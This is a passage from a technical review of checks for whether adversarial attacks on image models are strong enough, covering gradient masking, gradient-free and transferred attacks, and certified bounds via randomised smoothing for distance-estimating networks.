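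**The error an attack finds should not fall when the perturbation budget grows.** Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the true worst-case error cannot be smaller at 8/255. If the measured error is smaller, the attack at 8/255 failed to find a perturbation as damaging as the one found at 4/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports this kind of inconsistency for APGD on a VGG-16 network.

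At very large budgets, the model's predictions on the test set show how large an error the attack should be able to reach. With pixels from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, an attacker can turn any test image into any other. Suppose the predictions run from 6 to 75 m. For an image with a reference of 20 m, an error of 55 m must then be possible, so PGD has failed if it finds only 30 m. This check needs no gradients, but it gives little evidence about whether the attack also fails at small budgets.

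**An iterative attack should cause more error than a single-step attack or random noise.** Athalye and colleagues suggest that an iterative attack that does worse than the single-step FGSM is probably stuck at a local optimum. Doing worse than random noise is an even clearer sign of failure, but an attack can beat noise and still be very weak. For a linear model with 100,000 equally important pixels, the best of 100,000 uniformly random perturbations typically reaches only 0.8% of the maximum error, so an attack that reached just 1% would beat it.

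**More iterations and restarts should eventually stop helping.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the result improves. In one of Pintor and colleagues' tests, going from 10 to 100 steps reduced a defence's accuracy from 48% to 0%. Their automatic version of this check flags an attack if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss so far.

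That check can miss problems in two cases. If the schedule shrinks the step almost to zero, the curve flattens whether or not the attack has found a maximum, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole run with twice as many steps. The curve is also flat if the gradient is zero from the start. Evaluators can catch this by counting zero gradients on a few images before the main test, as Pintor and colleagues do.

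**A gradient-free or transferred attack should not find larger errors than PGD.** SPSA, a gradient-free method, moves all pixels up or down at random by a small amount h, then moves them the opposite way and compares the two outputs. The difference gives a rough estimate of the slope. When a model rounds its output, backpropagation returns zero, but SPSA still works if h is large enough to change the output by several rounding steps. SPSA has less information than PGD and may need over 100,000 model runs per image, so it should normally find smaller errors. If it finds larger ones, PGD's gradients are probably faulty.

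A transferred attack also avoids the suspect gradients, by computing the perturbation on a similar model. If the target model rounds its output, the obvious substitute is the same model without the rounding. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, since an average can hide individual failures.

### Passing every check is still not proof

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks for one defended classifier. Its accuracy was 76.8% after one step of PGD and 44.8% after 40. Accuracy was 70.1% under perturbations from another network, and it fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew. For each image still classified correctly after PGD, 100,000 random perturbations caused no errors. Yet the stronger AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.4%, so PGD had overestimated robustness by more than five points.

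Popovic and colleagues' noisy network is a more serious counterexample, because it passed all five checks but its apparent gain disappeared under EOT. Carlini and colleagues had warned that their checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient, and Croce and Hein found that papers that tried to follow it could still get the evaluation wrong. A failed check is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one.

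### Does the path of an attack reveal robustness?

Durgule examined whether the path of a PGD run reveals more than its final result. The study used three copies of a small network that classifies clothing images. One had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their accuracies were:

| Training | Clean images | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
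| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded single 20-step runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. At each step, the study measured the loss, the similarity between successive gradient directions, and whether the network had made its first mistake.

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. These curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks are almost equally accurate, so one would expect the curves to be similar. At a budget of 0.2, the networks' accuracies differ by 60 points, and Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness. The result does not show this, because the curves come from attacks with the smaller budget.

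Gradient similarity differed much more. At the first step it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A steady gradient direction is therefore not necessary for robustness.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks best. This measure is close to robust accuracy, because an image survives the attack if the network never makes a mistake on it. The study therefore gives little reason to think the shape of the path can independently predict robustness. It also covers only one small architecture and one dataset.

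For a distance estimator, the loss curve is more directly useful than gradient similarity. If the objective is the error, the curve shows the quantity the test measures. Gradient similarity can still help explain a poor result, since successive gradients that point in opposite directions suggest that the steps are too large.

### Limiting the error from above

A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the error that any allowed perturbation can cause. The true worst-case error lies between the largest error PGD finds and this bound.

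In the two-pixel example, d = 20 + 12δ₁ − 100δ₁² + δ₂, each pixel can change by up to 0.1. The term 12δ₁ can add at most 1.2 m, the squared term can add nothing, and δ₂ can add at most 0.1 m, so no attack can raise the estimate by more than 1.3 m. Fixed-step PGD raised it by 0.42 m, so the true maximum lies between 0.42 and 1.3 m. That maximum is 0.46 m. The bound is loose because it treats 12δ₁ and −100δ₁² separately, although both depend on δ₁.

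For large networks, a common approach is randomised smoothing. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) defines the smoothed version of a regression model f as

g(x) = E[f(x + η)],

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input value. The new model g outputs the average prediction over many noisy copies of the input, and f needs no retraining. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) seeks the largest ℓ2 radius R within which g is certain to stay within a chosen distance of its clean prediction.

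A basic bound follows from how much two Gaussian distributions overlap. If f always outputs between 0 and 80 m, a perturbation of ℓ2 length R can change g by at most

80 · (2Φ(R/2σ) − 1) metres,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For R = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, this is 12.7 m.

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes another version, which outputs the median of the noisy predictions instead of the average. With the same R and σ, the median under attack must stay between roughly the 34th and 66th percentiles of the clean image's noisy predictions. If those are 19.4 m and 20.7 m, no perturbation of length R can push the estimate outside that range. The median also works when the model's output has no fixed limits.

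These guarantees apply only to the smoothed model g, so the matching PGD test must attack g, with gradients averaged over the noise. Evaluators also have to estimate g from a finite number of noisy samples, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, as *Position* (2025) explains for classifiers.

The norm is a bigger obstacle to certifying robustness against the attacks used in most perception tests. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), standard Gaussian smoothing certifies only ℓ2 balls. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. At σ = 0.25, the basic bound for that length is the full 80 m, which is uninformative. A σ large enough to give a useful bound would add so much noise that it would obscure the image.

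Scores computed from gradients do not certify robustness, even when they look like bounds. CLEVER, for example, estimates the smallest perturbation that can fool a classifier. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that masked gradients can make this estimate too large. Masked gradients can also make a PGD attack fail, so a CLEVER score and a PGD result can agree and both be wrong.
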